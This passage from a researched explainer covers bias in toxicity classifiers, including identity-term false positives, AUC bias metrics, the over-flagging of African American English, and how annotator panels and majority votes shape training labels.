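Adding sentences with harmless mentions of the groups cut the false positive differences by 29%, with almost no loss in overall performance. Random additions didn't help, which is good evidence that the shortage of harmless mentions was a cause. But most of the difference remained, so either the added sentences were too few or too unlike real comments, or there was also another cause.

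Dixon and colleagues distinguished a biased score from unfair treatment. A site that deletes high-scoring comments would make it harder to talk about gay life. A site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, might publish harmless comments containing "gay" sooner than other comments.

### Comparing error rates

The simplest test from this work compares error rates by subgroup, meaning the comments that mention a particular group. A single mistake, however absurd, proves little about bias without that comparison. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested small open language models as moderators and found that Llama 3.1 8B flagged a harmless personal disclosure, but also flagged 85% of harmless items of every kind.

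In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) divide the share of harmless comments about a group that a filter flags by the share of all harmless comments it flags. If a filter flags 6% of harmless comments about Muslims and 2% of all harmless comments, the ratio is 3. They tested five moderation services and found ratios above 1 for most groups.

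An error rate applies to one threshold, so a site that chooses another may see a larger or smaller gap. The comparison also assumes that each group's comments are equally hard to judge. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Moderation* that if the sample for one group contains more borderline comments, its error rates will rise even if the filter treats the group's name like any other word. These subgroups also consist of comments about a group, so they can't show how a classifier treats comments by its members, which is the main concern with dialect.

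### Comparing scores at every threshold

AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but calculating it separately for each group can hide the bias researchers are looking for. These invented scores show why.

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention gay people | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.95 |
| All other comments | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.80 |

Among the comments that mention gay people, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But no single threshold separates all toxic comments from all harmless ones, because any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment at 0.60 also flags the harmless one at 0.70.

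Dixon and colleagues' first solution was to mix each group's comments with a sample of all comments and calculate the AUC of the mixture. This worked on their templates, where half the sentences for every term were toxic. It can over- or understate the bias when some groups' comments are toxic more often than others', as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues acknowledged in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). They recommended three separate measures instead:

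- **Subgroup AUC** compares harmless and toxic comments that mention the group. In the example it is 1.
- **Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC** compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. In the example, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so it is 0.75. A low value warns of false positives.
- **Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC** compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. In the example it is 1. A low value warns of missed abuse.

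The first version of Perspective API's toxicity classifier showed the pattern in the example. On template sentences with "gay", Borkan and colleagues measured a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.57. For "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. In a later version, after Jigsaw added harmless examples, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual".

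The results were weaker on real comments. The repaired version did better on most groups in comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most examples, but little changed when longer comments were included. Even on short comments, it did no better for those that mentioned Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

All three AUCs can be high even when a group's harmless comments score too high, as long as those comments score below the toxic ones. For template sentences with "black", the repaired classifier had a BPSN AUC of 1.0. But another of Borkan and colleagues' measures implies that a harmless sentence with "black" scored higher than a harmless sentence without it about 82% of the time. A site with a very low threshold could still flag more of the harmless sentences with "black".

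### Swapping the identity term

A more direct test changes only the identity term in a sentence. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and found that it gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

With invented scores, a swap might look like this:

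| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| My gay neighbour is moving out on Friday. | 0.62 |
| My Muslim neighbour is moving out on Friday. | 0.41 |
| My Christian neighbour is moving out on Friday. | 0.10 |
| My straight neighbour is moving out on Friday. | 0.08 |

The gap for the first sentence is the average difference between its score and the other three, (0.21 + 0.52 + 0.54) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.42. At a threshold of 0.5, a site would flag only the sentence about the gay neighbour. The sentences differ only in the identity term, so that term must have caused the difference in scores, rather than one group's comments being harder to judge.

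Equal scores can still be wrong. As a fix, Garg and colleagues replaced every identity term on a list with the same placeholder. The swap gap fell to zero because the classifier could no longer distinguish the terms. It scored "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61 each, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would have wrongly flagged both.

Unequal scores can also be right. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a classifier that scored them equally would be wrong. "Black power" and "White power" should also get different scores, but Google's advertising tool got them the wrong way round. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrated on comments that annotators had judged harmless, where swapping one group's name for another is less likely to change the meaning. Hartmann and colleagues likewise limited their swaps to 34 neutral pairs of terms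 when testing commercial services.

A swap test also covers only the words on its list. The placeholder repair barely helped with identity terms that Garg and colleagues had left out of training, reducing their average gap only from 0.091 to 0.090. Changing one word also can't turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple". *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) extends the method to people's names, since a name that often appears in hostile sentences can pick up a negative association, as "gay" did.

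Results from templates also depend on their wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote five of Jigsaw's templates in 43 ways that kept roughly the same meaning, for example by changing "is a" to "can be described as a". This lowered the tested classifier's false positive equality difference by 25% and raised its false negative equality difference by 127%. A large gap on templates is a good reason to suspect a classifier of bias, but a small difference between two classifiers may be due to phrasing.

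Language models can carry associations that no list of words would capture. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive term. Three other models were prompted to describe hypothetical scenarios, including who had written each comment and in what situation. Politics and conspiracy theories featured more strongly in the scenarios for comments that the models had wrongly flagged than in those for comments they had correctly passed. Race did not stand out in the scenarios for wrongly flagged comments, but women tended to appear more than men. Adding short topic cues before comments also changed the false positive rates.

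## Why is African American English flagged more often?

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. Identity terms cannot fully explain why classifiers flag posts in AAE, because such a post may not name any social group. In 2019 two research teams showed that classifiers trained on widely used datasets of labelled tweets flagged AAE up to two or three times as often as the English associated with white Americans.

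AAE differs from standard American English in grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Most of the examples below come from *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022).

| AAE | Standard English | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| They walking too fast | They are walking too fast | No form of "be" is needed |
| I be at the office by 7:30 | I am usually at the office by 7:30 | "Be" marks a habit |
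| I been knowing that | I have known that for a long time | "Been" marks something long established |
| He don't want no teacher yelling at him | He doesn't want a teacher yelling at him | Negatives agree with each other |
| My phone finna die | My phone is about to die | "Finna", from "fixing to", marks the near future |

African American English has ordinary uses for words that outsiders tend to read as rude. Many Black speakers use the n-word, with a final "-a", to mean a friend or simply a man. "Ass" can add emphasis or stand in for a pronoun, so "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 0.95 and the second 0.06.

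### Estimating dialect from words and neighbourhoods

To test for this bias on a large scale, researchers need millions of tweets sorted by dialect. Few Twitter users state their race, so *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) started from location. It matched 59.2 million tweets, sent by 2.8 million people from known locations in the United States in 2013, to the racial make-up of the local census block group, an area with typically 600 to 3,000 residents. It then averaged the figures for each person.

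Their statistical model learned four vocabularies from these tweets, one for each census category: white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Its starting estimate is that someone who tweets from places that are 80% Black will draw about 80% of their words from the vocabulary associated with Black residents. It then adjusts this estimate to fit the words in each tweet. A tweet's AAE score is the estimated share of its words that come from the Black-associated vocabulary, so a person in a mostly Black neighbourhood can get a high score for one tweet and a low score for the next. Researchers often count a tweet as AAE if it scores above 0.8.

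The model learned features that linguists had already described. The spelling "sholl", for "sure", was about 1,800 times as likely in the Black-associated vocabulary as in the others. Constructions like "I be tripping" were 12 times as common in tweets by people with high AAE scores as in tweets by people who mostly used the white-associated vocabulary.

The model measures which words are associated with which neighbourhoods, so its scores don't show whether a writer is Black or fluent in AAE. For this reason, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, hesitated to call its output "AAE" and preferred "AA-aligned" and "white-aligned". When Sap and colleagues compared the scores with the race that Twitter users had reported in a survey, the correlation was only 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

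Blodgett and O'Connor found that standard language-processing software handled African American English (AAE) badly. A popular language-identification program classified two AAE tweets as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence, probably because it had been trained on too little AAE. Classifiers of offensive speech had a different problem. At least one of their main training datasets contained a lot of AAE, and nearly all of it was labeled "offensive".

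### Labels and classifiers

Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets, named here after their lead creators. The Davidson collection has 24,783 tweets, which its creators found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. Paid online workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta collection has about 100,000 tweets, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none.

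In the Davidson collection, the correlation between a tweet's AAE score and the label "offensive" was 0.42. In the Founta collection, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. The more serious labels were less closely related to dialect. The correlation was 0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta collection and slightly below zero for "hate speech" in the Davidson collection.

The team then trained a classifier on most of each collection and tested it on the rest.

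| | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson: wrongly classed as hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Founta: wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta: wrongly classed as hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, yet it flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive. This is possible because there were few such tweets. The classifier got 5.7% of all AAE tweets wrong, so at most about 12% of AAE tweets can have lacked the "offensive" label (0.057 ÷ 0.463 ≈ 0.12). Like the word "gay" in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, AAE appeared in the training data mostly in examples that annotators had marked as bad.

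The search for tweets helps to explain this. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, note that it began with thousands of Hatebase terms, but some terms associated with AAE were much more common on Twitter than the rest. The search therefore oversampled AAE, specifically tweets containing words that annotators were likely to find offensive.

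The 46% figure also depends on the annotators' labels being correct. If the annotators misread some harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the actual false positive rate could be higher.

Sap and colleagues next ran the classifiers on 56 million tweets with estimated dialects from outside the two collections. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's average probabilities of abuse were 24.6% and 11.4%, respectively.

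A third set of tweets did not rely on the dialect model. It contained 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had told researchers their race, including 374 Black and 3,184 white users. The average probability of being offensive was 20.0% for tweets by Black users and 13.5% for those by white users, a ratio of about 1.5. This gap is smaller than the one in the dialect comparison, probably because many Black users write in standard English some or all of the time. These results are better evidence about race than the dialect comparison, which is more informative about AAE.

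Nobody had labelled these outside tweets for offensiveness, so the comparisons can show unequal flagging but not unequal error rates. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, and acknowledged that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

They also ran tweets through Perspective, the only tool in the study that websites used for moderation. Its scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson collection and 0.45 in the Founta collection, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of the tweets with estimated dialects. Their correlation with the author being Black was 0.04. So although Perspective could badly misjudge particular phrases, a tweet's dialect was a very weak predictor of its score in everyday use.

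### Telling annotators who probably wrote the tweet

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would judge AAE differently if they knew it was AAE. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and collected five judgements on each of 1,351 tweets from the two collections. A control group of 110 workers saw only the text. Another 143 also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and 81 saw the author's likely race. Each worker said whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

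| Share of AAE judgements answering "yes" | Text only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to say that an AAE tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race significantly reduced how often they took offence themselves.

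However, the instructions told both groups that the n-word with a final "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or among Black speakers, and gave a harmless example. Some workers may have followed that guidance instead of judging for themselves, or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white. The experiment shows that a label can depend on what the annotator knows about the speaker as well as on the words. It doesn't show which label was right. Annotators' own beliefs about race also affect their labels.

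### Five collections, one pattern

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested whether the problem extended beyond a few collections. They trained simple classifiers, which relied on words and short phrases, on five collections. The first two were the Davidson collection, which Davidson had helped create, and the Founta collection. The third was Waseem and Hovy's, with its single prolific author of racist tweets. The fourth was a related set that Waseem had asked feminist and anti-racism activists to label, and the fifth was a harassment collection by Golbeck and colleagues.

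The researchers ran each classifier on repeated samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used the Black-associated vocabulary and 14.5 million by people who mostly used the white-associated vocabulary.

| Training collection | Class | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
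| Waseem | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| | Racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

In nine of the eleven comparisons, the classifiers flagged Black-aligned tweets significantly more often than white-aligned tweets. One of the two exceptions was racism in Waseem and Hovy's data, where white-aligned tweets were flagged more often, but that classifier detected hardly any racism in either group. Most of its racist training examples were anti-Muslim. Black-aligned tweets were still flagged more often for sexism when activists had labeled the training data.

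These are again rates of flagging, without labels to show which flags were wrong. Sorting tweets by AAE score will also exaggerate the gap if a swear word raises both a tweet's AAE score and its chance of being flagged. The survey data that Sap and colleagues used don't have this problem and show a smaller gap in the same direction.

To test whether word frequency explained the results, Davidson and colleagues compared tweets that contained the same word. The n-word with a final "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned tweets. Most disparities shrank in this comparison, and some reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the Davidson classifier labeled 58% of Black-aligned tweets "hate speech" and 42% "offensive", compared with 65% and 35% of white-aligned tweets.

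Added together, though, these figures show that the classifier flagged nearly every tweet containing the word, whoever wrote it. The same was true of the Founta classifier for both words. Dialect did affect the label a tweet got, and this would matter on a platform that punishes hate speech more severely than other flagged speech. For tweets with "bitch", the Founta classifier chose "hate speech" for 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

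The two words still can't explain most of the overall gap. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive, compared with 8.4% of white-aligned tweets, a difference of nearly 14 percentage points. At most 4% of Black-aligned tweets contained either word, so even if the classifier flagged all of them, they would account for less than a third of the difference. Grammar and other words, such as "ass", could account for some of the rest.

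### Grammar or swearing?

Harris and colleagues tried to separate the two. They trained newer classifiers on the Davidson and Founta collections and ran them on 50,000 tweets with AAE scores of at least 0.9. They then took about 6,000 of these tweets that contained swear words or slurs and used software to replace those words with milder ones of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the n-word.

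| Classifier and class | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson: hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta: hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The substitution made a large difference, particularly to the Founta classifier's hate speech label. But the Davidson classifier still labeled 64% of the reworded tweets offensive, compared with 28% of the full set of AAE tweets. Some tweets were insults in any wording ("Brittany dry butt"), and the software didn't always succeed. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 tweets by hand, it had removed every swear word and kept the meaning in 78%.

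Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023) repeated this part of the study in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They broadly confirmed that swear words affect the classification of AAE, but found that the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

Grammar seemed to matter little, but the test could have missed an effect. Harris and colleagues searched for four kinds of AAE construction, such as "finna" or habitual "be". The Davidson classifier labeled 25% to 29% of the tweets with each kind as offensive, close to the 28% for all the AAE tweets. Because both groups were in AAE, any general effect of AAE grammar would have raised the scores of both. A stronger test would compare each tweet with a version in standard grammar, as Harris and colleagues recommend.

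The study also had no white-aligned tweets, so it can't show how much of the racial gap is due to swearing. It does show that single words strongly affect how these classifiers treat AAE, and that cleaning up the vocabulary would only partly fix the problem.

### Is flagging profanity a mistake?

Someone might object that the classifiers were working correctly. If AAE speakers swear more on Twitter and a forum bans swearing, then equal enforcement will have a disparate impact, removing more of their posts even if error rates are the same across groups.

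According to Harris and colleagues, the Davidson collection's "offensive" label covers any text with profanity, whether or not it hurts anyone. "I saw his ass yesterday" arguably fits that label, and a website for children might want to filter it out. But the sentence harasses nobody, so a platform that uses scores for this label to enforce a rule against harassment or hate speech would be wrong to remove it.

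Classifiers can distinguish harmless swearing from abuse. HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, includes harmless swearing such as "That's a great fucking idea" and reclaimed slurs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that four models tested in 2021, two of them commercial, classified the swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs right. The paper suggests that the models' training data included plenty of harmless swearing but few examples of slurs used in solidarity.

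Critics of the Davidson collection argued that nobody should ever label the "-a" form of the n-word offensive, because so many AAE speakers use it innocuously. Davidson and colleagues accept that platforms shouldn't penalise Black users for the word, but ask what should happen when a white user directs it at a Black user. A friendly post and a hostile one could have identical text, and a classifier that sees only the text has to make the same decision about both, so it will either remove some friendly posts or leave up some hostile ones.

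### Do language models have the same prejudice?

LLMs may be better at recognising a friendly use of a word, but several studies suggest that they associate AAE itself with bad qualities. These studies tested how LLMs describe speakers, score answers or continue text, not how they decide whether a post breaks a rule, so they point to a risk for moderation but don't measure it.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", along with standard English versions. They compared the adjectives the models associated with the speakers, without mentioning race in any prompt.

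The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were among the five that Americans associated most strongly with Black people in studies from 1933 and 1951. On average, the models' top adjectives for AAE speakers were more negative than those people chose for African Americans in either of those studies or any later one. Yet when researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the top adjectives were all positive. OpenAI had trained both models on people's ratings of their answers, which seems to have improved what they wrote about race without removing their bias against the dialect.

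Swearing can't explain these results, because the example above contains none. Each of the eight grammar and spelling features that Hofmann and colleagues examined, including "finna" and a missing "is", triggered negative associations by itself. The models didn't respond the same way to Appalachian English or text with random errors, so a general bias against nonstandard writing doesn't explain the results either. The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE.

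The same associations could affect moderation. The models linked AAE with adjectives such as "rude" and "aggressive", and a moderator has to judge whether a post is either. But describing a speaker is a different task from applying a written rule to a post, and by late 2026 these models were several generations old.

A second study tested reward models, which score an LLM's answers during training so that it learns to produce the kind people prefer. If a reward model misjudges AAE, the LLM may learn to do so too. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used software to convert 1,843 test questions and their answers into AAE, then gave both versions to 17 reward models. On average, the models chose the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a model scored a refusal to reveal a partner's iPhone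 PIN above an answer that gave out a PIN when both were in standard English, but reversed that ranking in AAE.

All 17 reward models scored standard English higher than African American English (AAE) produced by translation software, though stilted translation may partly explain this. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 real AAE texts with standard English versions written by people, nine models scored the AAE significantly higher, six scored the standard English higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test was also inconclusive because the texts came without the questions that reward models normally see. The evidence that reward models more often choose the worse answer in AAE is stronger than the evidence that they score the dialect itself lower.

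*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) extended the evidence to six newer open models, using 17,479 real AAE tweets and standard English translations. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six assigned a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole collection, every model assigned a higher probability to the standard continuation, even after AAE text. When researchers instead asked the models to choose between two continuations, Gemma-3 picked the AAE version 63% of the time after AAE text, and DeepSeek-R1 picked it close to 50% of the time. A preference for standard English may mean only that a model was trained on much more of it.

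The audit also tested sentiment labelling, which is closer to moderation. The models labelled the AAE and standard versions of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. To reduce the effect of translation errors, the researchers translated the standard version back into AAE and kept only tweets whose two AAE versions got the same label. The standard version still got a different label in 13% of cases for Gemma-3 and 48% for Llama-3.1-70B. A different label isn't necessarily a harsher one, but a moderator whose decisions changed with the dialect this often would be unreliable for AAE speakers.

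Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were associated with the strongest preference for standard English in all six models. This doesn't contradict Harris and colleagues, because they looked for an effect of grammar on toxicity labels and had no standard English for comparison.

Dialect doesn't always make a model more restrictive. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), two chatbots refused more often when the prompt stated that the user was Black, but almost never when the request was written in AAE.

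## Whose judgement do the training labels record?

The classifiers in the dialect studies labelled harmless tweets offensive partly because annotators had labelled similar tweets offensive. Each annotated label sums up a few people's answers to a particular question, so different people, or a different way of combining the answers, can produce a different label for the same words.

### How a post gets its label

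*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes one labelling job in detail. The team, from Google and its Jigsaw unit, used an outside company to recruit English-speaking Americans aged 18 to 35. Candidates had to get at least 75% of the answers right on a screening test, and the company chose the highest scorers. These annotators rated comments from news sites on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Each comment got five ratings from each group of annotators in the study. The team trained a classifier on the share of annotators who had called a comment toxic, whereas many other datasets keep only the majority's answer.

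A screening test removes careless annotators, but it can also remove people who disagree with whoever wrote the answer key. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about Black and LGBTQ people out of their test. Pay can also push annotators towards the expected answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers who guess what the client wants because a client who dislikes their answers may refuse to pay.

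Annotators often see only the text, without the author's name or the rest of the thread, so they have to guess who wrote it. The dialect experiment showed that a single fact about the author can change how they label it.

The question annotators are asked can be unclear. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its annotation scheme let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The definition also doesn't specify which people would have to leave, though the same joke may drive one reader out of a discussion and make another stay.

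### What a majority vote leaves out

Suppose 20% of annotators recognise that a post uses a slur in a reclaimed way, and the other 80% take it for abuse. If five annotators chosen at random vote on the post, at least three have to recognise the reclaimed use for the final label to be "harmless". The chance of this is:

P(3 or more of 5) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

So the post would get the right label about 6% of the time. About two-thirds of such panels would include at least one person who understood the post, but in more than nine in ten of those panels, the other members would outvote them.

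| Annotators who recognise the reclaimed use | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |

Adding annotators from the same pool makes the minority's view less likely to prevail, because a larger panel reflects the pool more closely. Changing who is in the pool matters much more. Training on the share of votes, as Goyal and colleagues did, preserves the dissent, but a classifier that learned those shares perfectly would still give this post a score of about 0.8, which many websites would flag.

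Annotators often disagree about how to label a post. In HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, three annotators labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels was 80% accurate on test posts with unanimous labels and 58% accurate on the rest. Its training labels did not record which posts had divided annotators, and its confidence still averaged 71% when it misclassified posts that had split them between "hate speech" and "offensive".

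Some of these splits may be due to careless reading. But HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice. Among pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% had highlights that overlapped by at least half. These annotators had noticed much the same words but set different thresholds for hate speech. With only three votes per post, Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell whether a particular dissenter had a different standard or had made a mistake.

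A few annotators can also strongly influence a collection's labels. According to *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), one person helped decide the labels of 5,730 HateXplain posts, about 28% of the collection. In another collection, SBIC, 80% of the annotators were white. About 17% of its Black annotators disagreed with a final label at least once, compared with 12% of white annotators. This comparison is only suggestive, since people who label more posts have more chances to be outvoted.

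Majority labels can differ from the judgement of many annotators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) examined 14,071 texts that 1,481 people had labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. After allowing for chance, the majority labels agreed poorly with those given by about a third of these people.

### Annotators' beliefs and identities

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested which annotators object to which posts. They asked 641 Americans, 85% of them white and 13% Black, to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE, and five contained swearing but insulted no group. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard set that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

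People who scored higher on this measure of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. The same people were slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between white and Black annotators in how offensive they found AAE, though they had expected white annotators to find it more offensive. Because that study used only five posts, they ran a second in which 173 people rated 571 posts, some with swear words or reclaimed slurs. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, especially those containing the n-word with a final "-a". The annotator's race again made no significant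 difference.

These results count against the simple explanation that classifiers penalise AAE because most annotators are white. Black Americans disagree among themselves about the dialect, and many white Americans know it from social media. A company that recruited more Black annotators but changed nothing else might therefore get similar labels for AAE.

The team also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings in the second study. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people who scored above average on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those given by everyone else. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers describe this analysis as a pilot.

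Goyal and colleagues tested the effect of identity on a much larger set of comments. They had three groups rate the same 25,500 comments: African Americans, LGBTQ Americans, and a control group who were neither. The average differences were small. If the LGBTQ group had called 20 of every 100 comments attacks on someone's identity, the control group would have called between 18 and 19. The African American group was more likely than the control group to see threats and identity attacks, but less likely to see insults. Those two groups did not differ significantly on overall toxicity.

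Some comments divided the groups sharply. All five African American annotators, but none of the control group, objected to a comment that pointedly noted that a killer was Black and the victims white. Four of the five control annotators, but none of the LGBTQ group, called the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic. The average ratings of the African American and control groups differed by at least one point on about 12% of comments, and the figure was almost the same for the LGBTQ group. Identity does not explain all of these differences, because two panels of five people from the same group would also sometimes disagree.

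The team then trained a classifier on each group's labels. The classifier trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels was better than the control classifier at rating harmless sentences containing "queer" or "homosexual" as less toxic than toxic sentences without those words. The classifier trained on African American annotators' labels did better than the control on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". Labels from one affected group can therefore make a classifier worse at scoring sentences that mention another.

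*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found a larger difference for LGBTQ people in a separate survey. Their odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other participants. If other participants had a 30% chance of flagging a comment, LGBTQ participants would have a 41% chance. The odds for racial and ethnic minorities were only 1.13 times those of other participants. Annotators who flag more comments may help a classifier catch abuse that others miss, but they could also make it stricter with their own group's speech.

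In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared different groups' opinions with the labels in existing datasets. They recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through a website that offers people a chance to learn about themselves. Of these, 484 judged whether 300 posts from the Dynahate dataset were hate speech. They averaged each group's answers for each post, then calculated how closely the averages followed Dynahate's labels and Perspective's scores.

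| Volunteers | Ratings given | Correlation with Dynahate | Correlation with Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,831 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Asian | 644 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Black | 287 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Latino | 239 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Native English speakers | 3,622 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Other first languages | 1,020 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Dynahate's labels were closest to the views of white people and native English speakers, who also made up most of its original annotators. Perspective's scores, by contrast, correlated less with the views of white volunteers than with those of volunteers from any other ethnic group, which surprised the researchers.

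The number of ratings may explain part of the Dynahate gap. White volunteers gave about six ratings per post and Black volunteers about one. An average of six ratings has less random variation than a single rating, so it tends to correlate more strongly with any other measure. The study is good evidence that Dynahate resembles its annotators, but the sizes of the gaps between groups are less certain.

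### Disagreement within a community

If outsiders misread reclaimed slurs, one remedy is to hire annotators from the group that uses them. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether such annotators would agree with one another. They recruited Black, LGBTQ and women annotators through professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. Each annotator chose one slur that their community has reclaimed (the n-word, an anti-gay slur or "bitch") and judged 100 posts containing it, taken from Twitter and existing datasets. Of the 54 people who responded, 21 completed the task, so each slur had only six to nine annotators.

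The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

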